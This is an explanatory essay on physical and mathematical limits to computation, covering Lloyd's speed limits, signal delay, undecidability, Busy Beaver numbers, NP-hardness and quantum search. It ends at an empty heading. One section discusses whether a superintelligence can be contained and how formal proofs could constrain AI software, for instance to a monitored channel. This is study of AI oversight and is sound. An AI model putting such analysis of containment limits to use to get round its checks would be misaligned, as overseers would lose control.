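The strength of chemical bonds limits how fast ordinary matter can compute. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, flipping a bit 10^15 times a second takes 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, about the energy of a bond between atoms. Flipping bits much faster would start to break the material apart. Lloyd calculates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with 10^25 bits each performing 10^15 operations a second, could perform 10^40 operations a second in total. This is 10^23 times the generous estimate for the human brain used earlier.

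Heat would keep a practical machine far below that figure unless the machine was almost perfectly reversible. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth. To stay within one kilowatt, it could erase at most one bit per 3 × 10^16 operations.

Correcting errors unavoidably uses up blank bits, and Reilly and Lloyd (2025) calculate how many in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, a computation of t steps needs a supply of blank bits that grows as tε log(1/ε). A machine running at 10^40 operations a second and one kilowatt could tolerate only about one error in 10^18 operations, and nobody knows how to build hardware that reliable at that speed.

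Present machines are far from these limits. Reilly and Lloyd put the energy use of a modern transistor at about 10^-16 joules per operation, mostly because each operation moves many electrons. Nearly all of a machine's energy also remains in the form of mass and contributes nothing to its speed.

### Challenges to the speed limit

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a quantum system can change state. Deriving a limit on computing speed from it requires the assumption that each operation takes the machine to an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that this assumption can fail.

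Jordan's machine has a clock register that records how many gates it has applied. The clock starts in a superposition of many values, instead of stepping through them one at a time as an ordinary computer would. These values span a range about as long as the program itself, and idle steps before and after the program make room for them. The superposition then moves along the clock like a broad wave. Because it overlaps almost entirely with its state a moment earlier, it passes through only about three orthogonal states, however many gates the program has. In a worked example, the machine has at least an 88 percent chance of having finished the program when someone reads the result.

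The theorem alone therefore sets no upper limit on the number of operations per unit of energy. Jordan does not conclude that computers could be infinitely fast, because other physical facts limit their speed, such as how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals can travel between them. If bits sit 0.2 nanometres apart, roughly the spacing of atoms, light needs 7 × 10^-19 seconds to pass between neighbours. That delay would limit each bit to about 10^18 operations involving a neighbour per second, a thousand times the rate in Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter. Jordan also leaves open whether the scheme could survive noise, and whether its speed could keep rising without ever-stronger forces between the bits.

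Other results tighten the limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can reach the maximum speed. A bit with some chance of being in each of its possible states cannot reach it, and heat puts real bits in that condition. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity limits the accuracy of any clock, and that this lowers Lloyd's maximum by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing, in which each step waits for the one before. Even the serial maximum, about 5 × 10^41 operations a second, exceeds the estimate for ordinary matter. The exact form of the speed limit is thus unsettled, but other limits constrain computers in practice.

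### Signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, which crosses 10 centimetres in a third of a nanosecond, about one clock cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter and about 500 seconds to travel from the Sun to the Earth. The faster a machine thinks, the more these delays matter. The table converts each delay into the equivalent wait for a person, for machines that think 100 times and a million times as fast as a human.

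| Distance | Light delay | Equivalent wait at 100 times human speed | At a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 0.33 nanoseconds | 33 nanoseconds | 0.33 milliseconds |
| Earth's diameter | 43 milliseconds | 4.3 seconds | 12 hours |
| Earth to Sun | 500 seconds | 14 hours | 16 years |

Sandberg measures the problem by dividing the time a signal takes to cross the machine by the time one of its parts takes to complete a step. In a human brain, signals travel about 10 centimetres at about 100 metres a second, and a nerve cell takes about a millisecond per step, so the ratio is about 1. Light travels three million times as fast as a nerve signal, so a brain-sized machine whose signals travelled at the speed of light could run three million times as fast as a brain and be just as well connected.

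The faster a machine runs, the smaller it must be to avoid being slowed by signal delays. A human mind acts as a whole over some hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg estimates that a similar mind running at human speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down. At 100 times human speed, the distance falls to 300 kilometres, and at a million times, to 30 metres.

Packing a computer more tightly can reduce signal delay. In Lloyd's litre-sized computer, a bit could flip nearly ten billion times while light crossed the box, so the computer would have to do most of its work in parallel. Compressing the same kilogram as far as possible would produce a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. It would perform the same number of operations a second on only 4 × 10^16 bits, and each bit could communicate with every other in about the time of one flip, but the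 black hole would evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds.

Reilly and Lloyd doubt that anyone could program a black hole. It performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits, so it could not store the entropy from its errors unless fewer than about one operation in 10^15 went wrong. The user would then have to reconstruct the answer from its radiation, which might itself be an intractable computation.

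### Planet-sized machines

Sandberg sketches three enormous computers to see what physics would permit. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Gravity would crush a solid diamond much larger than this. Uranos is a swarm of processors around a star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Chronos is a ball with a radius of 100 kilometres and a mass of 5 × 10^35 kilograms that computes with nuclear reactions.

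| Machine | Distance across | Time per step | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 centimetres | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Zeus | 18,000 kilometres | 1 picosecond | 4 × 10^10 |
| Uranos | 300 million kilometres | 1 picosecond | 7 × 10^14 |
| Chronos | 200 kilometres | 4 × 10^-24 seconds | about 10^20 |

Wiring takes up most of Zeus's volume. If each processing node has 100 links and only one link in a hundred is long, the long links still take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. The nodes form a shell 1,350 metres thick around an interior full of cables. Sandberg estimates that Zeus could perform up to 10^49 operations a second, but this assumes 5 × 10^37 nodes, which at their stated size would fill hundreds of thousands of balls the size of Zeus. The shell has room for about 5 × 10^28 nodes. If each performed one operation per picosecond, the total would be 5 × 10^40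 operations a second, though a node that contained many processors could do more.

A spread-out computer is also easier to cool, because a ball's volume grows faster than its surface. A solid ball that produced as much heat per litre as a human brain, and could cool only by radiating from its surface, would reach 1,000 kelvin at a radius of about 12 metres. Zeus avoids overheating by being almost entirely reversible. At its working temperature of 4 kelvin it can shed only 10^10 watts, about the output of ten large power stations. Uranos can use 3 × 10^25 watts, but its parts are on average 11 light-minutes apart.

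Chronos is the least plausible of the three. Its mass would ordinarily collapse into a black hole 740,000 kilometres in radius, and Sandberg relies on extreme rotation to prevent this. It still shows that a small machine can be less unified than a large one. Chronos is far smaller than Zeus, but its parts are so fast that they would complete about 10^20 steps before a signal could arrive from the other side.

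### When one mind becomes many

A signal from the far side of Zeus takes 40 billion processor steps to arrive. At a nerve cell's pace of one step per millisecond, that many steps would take about 15 months. The equivalent delay for Uranos is about 21,000 years. With delays this long, the regions can't work together on every thought, so each would have to reach most of its conclusions from local information and send only the results.

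But a long delay does not by itself divide a mind. Sandberg points out that the human brain already works on several timescales. Fast, specialized systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones supervise them. People often feel they consciously decided on something that a faster system had already begun. Even after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, patients report feeling like one person. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could add more such layers. Its highest levels would be very slow, but it might still experience itself as one.

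Whether a planet-sized machine counts as one mind depends on its task. If it is testing a trillion candidate drugs, its regions can work separately and combine their results at the end, so delay hardly matters. A long chain of reasoning, in which every step needs the previous one, runs fastest in a small region and gains nothing from the rest of the planet. Decisions that depend on fresh information from everywhere are the hardest case. The machine can make them as a single agent only if it can wait at least a tenth of a second or so. When events move faster, its regions have to act separately, though they can still follow a shared policy.

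Signal delay therefore limits the size of a fast, unified mind, but it only weakly limits intelligence. The speed of light would not prevent a room-sized machine from thinking a million times as fast as a person and still acting as a whole. Larger systems would resemble a society of such machines, and a society can also be very capable.

### All the computation in the universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same speed limit to everything within the observable universe. He estimates the total energy by multiplying the density of matter, about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, by c² and by the volume that light could have crossed since the Big Bang. He then converts this energy into operations per second and multiplies by the universe's age, about 10^10 years. Lloyd calculates that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations, and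 that it could store about 10^90 bits if all its matter became radiation.

These order-of-magnitude figures assume the standard Big Bang model and treat all the energy in matter as available for computing. Including gravity would about double the number of operations and might raise the number of bits to 10^120, but Lloyd treats both results as provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. Lloyd generously estimated that all the world's computers had performed 10^31 operations in the two years up to about 2001. One kilogram of ordinary matter computing at its theoretical limit would match that total within a nanosecond.

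Lloyd interprets the total in three ways. It is the maximum number of operations that a computer made from all the matter in the universe could have performed so far. It is also the minimum number that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's history exactly. The third interpretation, that the universe is itself a computer that has performed this many operations, is more controversial, but the limit on machines does not depend on it.

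In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate how much energy a civilization could ever collect if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating at the rate set by a constant energy of empty space. In their scenario, the civilization sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light, which turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Expansion stretches and weakens the radiation, and radiation sent from beyond a certain distance never arrives. The civilization can collect at most 3.5 × 10^67 joules, one sixty-fourth of the energy now inside its cosmic event horizon (the distance beyond which events happening now can never be observed from here).

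The accelerating expansion again sets the lowest practical temperature for a computer, about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. Dividing the collected energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, the most the civilization could ever process. Computing at each outpost and sending home only the answers would avoid the loss from stretched radiation, but each outpost would have limited time before it lost contact. Krauss and Starkman find that this method yields only about a sixth as much.

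The bound is less general than it appears. It assumes that processing each bit uses kT ln 2 of energy, but a reversible computer could perform more operations on the same energy until its errors used up the supply. The bound also depends on how the universe expands in the future, and would be much stricter if the acceleration itself increased over time.

Both totals are vast, but a search that takes 2^n steps would use up either one at about n = 399.

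## Questions no program can always answer

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input.

It is often easy to tell whether a program will halt. One that just prints a line will halt, and one that only counts upwards won't. It is harder to tell for a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. That program halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle the conjecture since 1742.

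### Turing's proof

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide every case. The usual modern version of the proof has four steps.

1. Suppose someone has written a program H that does it. Given any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as the input to another program, or to itself.
3. Use H to build a second program, D. Given the text of a program P, D first uses H to find out whether P halts when P's input is its own text. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
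4. Run D on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how H works or how fast it runs. Turing stated his result for an imaginary computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any calculation that proceeds by definite steps. The thesis has no formal proof, because "definite steps" is an informal idea, but no known computer contradicts it. Even quantum computers don't, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though perhaps very slowly.

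An undecidable problem is different from one that is only slow to solve. An exhaustive search for a forced win in chess would take impractically long, but it would end. Running a program to see whether it halts gives an answer only if it does halt. A program still running after a billion years might stop in the next second or never, and no waiting time is long enough for all programs.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and loop, so watching it for long enough would in principle show whether it stops. But a memory of only 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible states, more than a computer made from the whole universe could run through. For real computers, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required.

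### Behaviour, proof and prediction

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide such a property for all programs. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of deciding whether a program is a password checker, meaning that it accepts exactly one input. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

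The proof shows that answering any of these questions would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints "yes". To find out whether a program P halts, remove P's own printing instructions, add one that prints "yes" after P finishes, and give the result to the checker. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so it cannot exist.

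Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, also follows from the halting problem. Suppose a system of axioms is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, and a program can check its proofs. The system can prove that a halting program halts by tracing its steps. If it also had a proof for every program that runs forever, showing that the program never halts, one could decide halting by searching through all possible proofs. Since that is impossible, some program runs forever but the system cannot prove that it does. Gödel's second theorem adds that the system cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger system may prove either of these statements, but there will be other true statements it cannot prove.

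The same obstacle rules out perfect learning from data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal prediction method, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^-L, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then predicts whatever the weighted majority of programs would output next. If the data follow any computable pattern, the predictions converge on it. But no machine can calculate the weights exactly, because that requires knowing which programs would eventually output the data and which would run forever without doing so. A machine can approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but it has no general way to tell how large the remaining error is.

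Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a manuscript by an internal OpenAI model on undecidability for equations guaranteed to have at most one such solution.

### How soon the limit appears

The Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, measure how complicated a program must be before it becomes hard to decide whether it will halt. They are defined for Turing machines that use only the symbols 0 and 1 and start on a tape of zeros. A machine with n states has n lines of instructions, each specifying what to write, which way to move and which line to use next, depending on the symbol the machine is reading. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the most steps that any n-state machine takes before halting.

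Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether any n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. No program can therefore compute S(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n, which means S(n) eventually outgrows every computable function.

The first four values of S are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a solution twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved in 2024 that S(5) is 47,176,870.

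There are almost 17 trillion five-state machines, which the collaboration cut to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant ones. No single method could settle them all, so its members wrote many programs, each able to decide a large family of machines. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before settling into an endless pattern. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, at one step per operation, would need ten seconds to run that many steps. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, verified the whole argument. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof checker, in July 2026, doing much of the work with the AI model Claude.

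The six-state case is still open. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound from June 2025 of about 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, where 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The bound is a tower of 10s whose height is itself a tower of 10s, and that second tower is 10↑↑8 levels high. Even the far smaller bound from 2022 has more digits than the universe has atoms, according to Quanta Magazine.

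On 30 October 2026, there were still 608 six-state Turing machines, counting equivalent ones once, that nobody had shown either to halt or to run forever. One of them, called Antihydra, starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down. It halts only if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. It will almost certainly never halt if odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to. But nobody knows how to prove that it runs forever, and the problem resembles others that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

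With more states, a machine can encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove that the 748-state machine runs forever, so it cannot establish the value of S(748). Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot even establish S(20). BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a contributor working with GPT-6 Astra announced a 256-state machine for which the standard axioms cannot settle whether it halts, and began a formal check of it.

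Individual cases can still be settled. The same bulletin describes a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17 million lines of Lean. The proof shows that the machine never halts, which running it for any length of time could not have shown.

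### Can a program check a superintelligence for harm?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue from the halting problem that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Their argument has six parts.

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R, which takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to its output.
2. Containing it means blocking R whenever it would harm people and allowing it otherwise. That takes a harm checker that is right in every case.
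3. R can simulate any Turing machine, and it has at least one operation that harms people and takes a finite time.
4. Now consider a program that runs some Turing machine T and then performs the harmful operation. Running T only moves symbols about and hurts nobody, so the program does harm if and only if T halts.
5. A perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.
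6. Since a superintelligence can run any program, no program can decide whether it is safe, and perfect containment is impossible.

Parts 4 and 5 are sound and amount to Rice's theorem applied to harm, but part 6 has a problem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas a developer needs to check one particular program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A machine that can run any program also won't necessarily run all of them. CSER suggests building AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

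Part 2 also sets a stricter standard than safety requires, since its checker must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A cautious checker could instead allow only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would sometimes refuse a harmless program, but it would never pass a harmful one, provided that the proofs used the right definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly conclude that any practical checker must have an error rate above zero, but all of its errors can be false alarms.

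This approach could cover a machine that writes its own software, as AI agents now routinely do. The machine would have to supply a proof with each new program before running it. Checking a proof is a routine calculation that always ends, although finding one may be very hard.

### Building only what can be proved

In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification. They thought it suited only highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. It had also required a great deal of labor. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

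Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much broader effort, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases had to fix the code before it could prove anything about it.

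EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. The proofs show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no physically possible computer could try them all. A proof can cover them together because it is based on the structure of the code. A program can therefore be verified even when it has too many possible inputs to test.

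The guarantee applies only to code that the entry points reach, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, a type much less common in desktop computers and servers than x86. It also doesn't establish that a library does its job correctly, since a program can return the wrong answer without crashing. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof covering one complete program for x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V.

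Claude's own reliability matters little here. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, a small, verified checker will reject it and the model can try again. The weak point is the statement being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that choosing these has become the bottleneck.

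For superintelligence, that bottleneck is severe. "Does not crash" can be defined exactly in terms of a processor's memory, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does not harm people", which would need a model of the world as well as of the machine. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone can state the control rules precisely. The verified libraries are also conventional software written by people, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Developers could still prove narrower claims about the software around an AI, for instance that the AI can send data only through a monitored channel. Such proofs would be useful, but they would fall far short of showing that the AI is harmless.

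### The same limit on people

Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and eraser, following strict rules, is in effect a universal machine. A person can carry out any program by hand, so the same theorem applies to predicting what people will do. CSER objects to part 6 of the argument on this basis, since nobody concludes from it that human conduct is unpredictable in principle.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that human minds escape the limit, because a mathematician can see the truth of a statement that a formal system cannot prove. But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent. A machine can also prove that if the system is consistent, then the statement is true. People have no infallible way of recognizing consistency either, and mathematicians have sometimes proposed axioms that turned out to contradict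 each other.

People and computers can still differ in how many individual cases they settle. The list of undecided six-state Turing machines fell from 964 on 8 September 2026 to 608 on 30 October, and BusyBeaverWiki credits much of September's progress to the growing use of AI solvers.

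## NP-hard problems and the cost of exhaustive search

No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. But if the proof is limited to a million symbols, a program can decide by checking every text up to that length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,700,000 such texts. In 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how much faster a machine could search. Nobody knows whether a really fast method exists. Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* quotes Gödel's opinion that such a method would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude", because machines could then take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

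### Checking and finding

In many practical problems, as in the search for a proof, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Computer scientists describe this difference using two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need the evidence. The conjecture P ≠ NP is that some problems in NP are not in P.

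The standard example of an NP-hard problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list, each involving three of the variables. Here is a formula with three variables and seven conditions.

| Condition | Values of x, y, z that violate it |
|---|---|
| x or y or z | false, false, false |
| x or y or not z | false, false, true |
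| x or not y or z | false, true, false |
| x or not y or not z | false, true, true |
| not x or y or z | true, false, false |
| not x or y or not z | true, false, true |
| not x or not y or not z | true, true, true |

Three variables have eight possible combinations of values, and each of the seven conditions rules out a different one. The only combination left, and so the formula's only solution, is x true, y true and z false. Anyone can check this solution by reading through the list once. Adding an eighth condition, "not x or not y or z", would leave no solution.

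Checking a proposed solution takes time roughly proportional to the number of conditions, and exhaustive search takes up to 2^n checks for n true-or-false variables. If a solution exists, the values of its variables are a short proof of that. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every problem with no solution.

A machine that could only determine whether a formula has a solution would still let us find one. We first use it to check whether the formula has a solution with x true. If it does, we set x to true; otherwise, we set x to false. We then do the same for each remaining variable, so finding a solution to a formula with n variables takes n checks.

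### How one problem can stand for all of NP

A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, 3-SAT reduces to the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph (a set of dots with lines joining some of them) contains a group of a given size in which every dot is joined to every other.

The formula above can be translated into a graph of 21 dots, with three dots for each condition, one for each way of satisfying it. Two dots are joined if they come from different conditions and do not contradict each other, as "x" and "not x" would. A clique of seven dots, all joined to one another, gives a way of satisfying every condition without contradiction. Such a clique exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding cliques would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

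In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. Their argument starts from the program that checks proposed solutions. A separate variable represents each bit of the computer's memory at each step of the check, including the bits that hold the proposed solution. Conditions on these variables require that the memory starts out correctly, that each step follows from the one before, and that the program finally accepts. Each bit depends on only a few others, so the conditions are short, and one can split them further until each contains three variables. The resulting formula has a solution exactly when some proposed solution would pass the check.

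A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time method for any one NP-hard problem would therefore give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. In 1972 Richard Karp used chains of reductions to show that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete, and other researchers have since added thousands.

### Which tasks are NP-hard

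Many of these problems come from logistics and engineering, and some come from AI. A small change in the task often separates an easy problem from an NP-hard one.

| Solvable in polynomial time | NP-hard in general |
|---|---|
| Finding the shortest road route between two cities | Finding the shortest round trip through every city on a list |
| Assigning one job to each worker at the lowest cost | Dividing jobs of different lengths among machines to finish as early as possible |
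| Finding some plan for rearranging stacks of blocks | Finding the plan with the fewest moves |
| Calculating probabilities when the diagram of causes has no loops | Calculating them for any diagram of causes |
| Satisfying conditions that each name two variables | Satisfying conditions that each name three |

The fourth row concerns Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which events influence which others. A doctor's program might use one to calculate the probability of a disease from a patient's symptoms. A reasoner that always calculated such probabilities exactly would have to solve an NP-hard problem.

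NP-hardness concerns the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, so many individual inputs may be easy. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, if all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest trip goes around it. Programs called SAT solvers also handle many industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables.

Some problems appear to be hard without being NP-hard. No known method factors large integers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, yet most researchers doubt that factoring is NP-hard. When the question is whether a number has a prime factor below some limit, the full list of its prime factors is short evidence for either answer, yes or no. If an NP-hard problem had this property, every no answer to a problem in NP would have short evidence too, which few experts believe. Some NP-hard problems provably take exponential time, such as deciding which side can force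 a win in chess on an n-by-n board with no limit on the length of games.

### How many variables a computer can search

Physical limits on computing determine how large a formula a machine can search exhaustively. A desktop computer that performs about 10^11 operations a second performs roughly 10^16 in a day. If testing one combination of values took a single operation, the computer could test every combination for a formula with 53 Boolean variables in that time. The 10^120 operations that Lloyd gives as the limit for the observable universe would be enough for about 399 variables.

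Better algorithms avoid trying every combination. PPSZ, named after its inventors, Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane, has the best proven guarantee for 3-SAT. It goes through the variables in random order. If a small group of conditions determines the next variable's value, PPSZ uses that value. Otherwise, it picks the value by coin toss.

Suppose PPSZ checks up to two conditions at a time and begins with x in the formula above. No two conditions determine x, so PPSZ guesses its value. If it guesses "true", the fifth and sixth conditions shrink to "y or z" and "y or not z", which together force y to be true. The last condition then forces z to be false. The run needs only one correct guess, so it succeeds half the time, compared with one time in eight if it had to guess all three variables.

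For a formula with exactly one solution, the proof shows that PPSZ has to guess only about 38.6 percent of the variables on average. The chance of guessing them all correctly is at least about 2^(−0.386n), so about 2^(0.386n) runs, or 1.307^n, should find the solution. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) gives a base of 1.307031578 for all 3-SAT formulas. The table shows what this algorithm and exhaustive search could do with various amounts of computation.

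| Computer | Operations | Variables at 2^n | Variables at 1.307^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, one day | 10^16 | 53 | 138 |
| A million H100 chips, one year | 3 × 10^28 | 95 | 245 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter at Lloyd's limit, one year | 3 × 10^47 | 158 | 408 |
| Observable universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 399 | about 1,030 |

More hardware helps so little because the number of variables in the largest solvable formula grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle ten more variables with exhaustive search, or about 26 more with PPSZ. Replacing the desktop computer with the whole universe multiplies the number of operations by 10^104 but the number of variables by only 7.5.

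A better algorithm can help much more than faster hardware. Reducing the number of steps from 2^n to 1.307^n lets any computer handle 2.6 times as many variables in the same time. The desktop computer would have to be more than 10^25 times as fast to search 138 variables exhaustively in a day. But the guaranteed running time has improved slowly. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), Jiang and Cai's result lowered the base only in the eighth decimal place. With 10^120 operations, that improvement adds less than a ten-thousandth of a variable.

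The figures in the table are rough. Testing a combination takes many operations, and if each test took a thousand, each exhaustive search could handle ten fewer variables. The PPSZ guarantee leaves out factors that grow polynomially with n and holds only for sufficiently large formulas. It also describes the worst case, so a computer may solve much larger formulas if they are easier.

Algorithms published in October 2026 have running times that grow more slowly than any exponential, but they don't change these figures. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates that no algorithm with the same basic design as Anthropic's can beat the older methods on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, shows that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits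 in a computer's memory.

### Grover's quantum search

Dividing the search among many ordinary processors speeds it up at most in proportion to their number. Even 10^20 processors would let an exhaustive search handle only 66 more variables in the same time. A quantum computer can hold all 2^n combinations at once in a superposition of n quantum bits, but measuring the bits reveals only one combination. If all combinations are equally likely, the result is no better than a random guess.

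Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, found a way to increase the right combination's probability before measurement. Each combination in a superposition has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the chance of reading that combination. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel as well as add. Grover's algorithm starts with equal amplitudes for all N combinations, then repeats two steps.

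1. Test all the combinations in superposition, and reverse the sign of the amplitude of any that is a solution.
2. Reflect every amplitude about the average, so that one lying below the average moves the same distance above it.

With the three-variable formula, N is 8 and every amplitude starts at 1/√8, or 0.354. Reversing the sign of the solution's amplitude lowers the average to 0.265. The reflection then raises the solution's amplitude to 0.884 and cuts the others to 0.177.

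| Rounds | Amplitude of the solution | Amplitude of each other combination | Chance of reading the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33% |

The third round makes the result worse, so the user has to know when to stop. For large N, the best number of rounds is about (π/4)√N. Each early round raises the solution's amplitude by about 2/√N. The chance of reading the solution is the square of the amplitude, so at first it grows with the square of the number of rounds, whereas each test in an ordinary search adds the same small amount of probability.

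Grover's algorithm therefore searches 2^n combinations in about 2^(n/2) rounds. This doubles the number of variables that a given number of operations can handle, from 53 to about 106 with 10^16 operations and from 399 to about 797 with 10^120. PPSZ on an ordinary computer can handle more, with limits of 138 and 1,030 variables. A quantum computer could combine the two methods by using Grover's steps to raise PPSZ's chance of guessing correctly. The running time would then grow as about 1.143^n, raising the limits to about 275 and 2,060 variables.

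The gain may be hard to achieve in practice. *From Leaves to Clusters* (2026) estimates that running Grover's search on formulas with 80 variables, seven in each condition, would need 321 quantum bits and, on average, about 2.7 × 10^17 successive layers of gates. At a million layers a second, this would take about 8,600 years. Quantum hardware also needs error correction, which slows it down. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) concluded that, with the methods of the time, a square-root gain was unlikely to offset this slowdown, while a fourth-root running time looked much more promising.

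### Why no quantum search is faster

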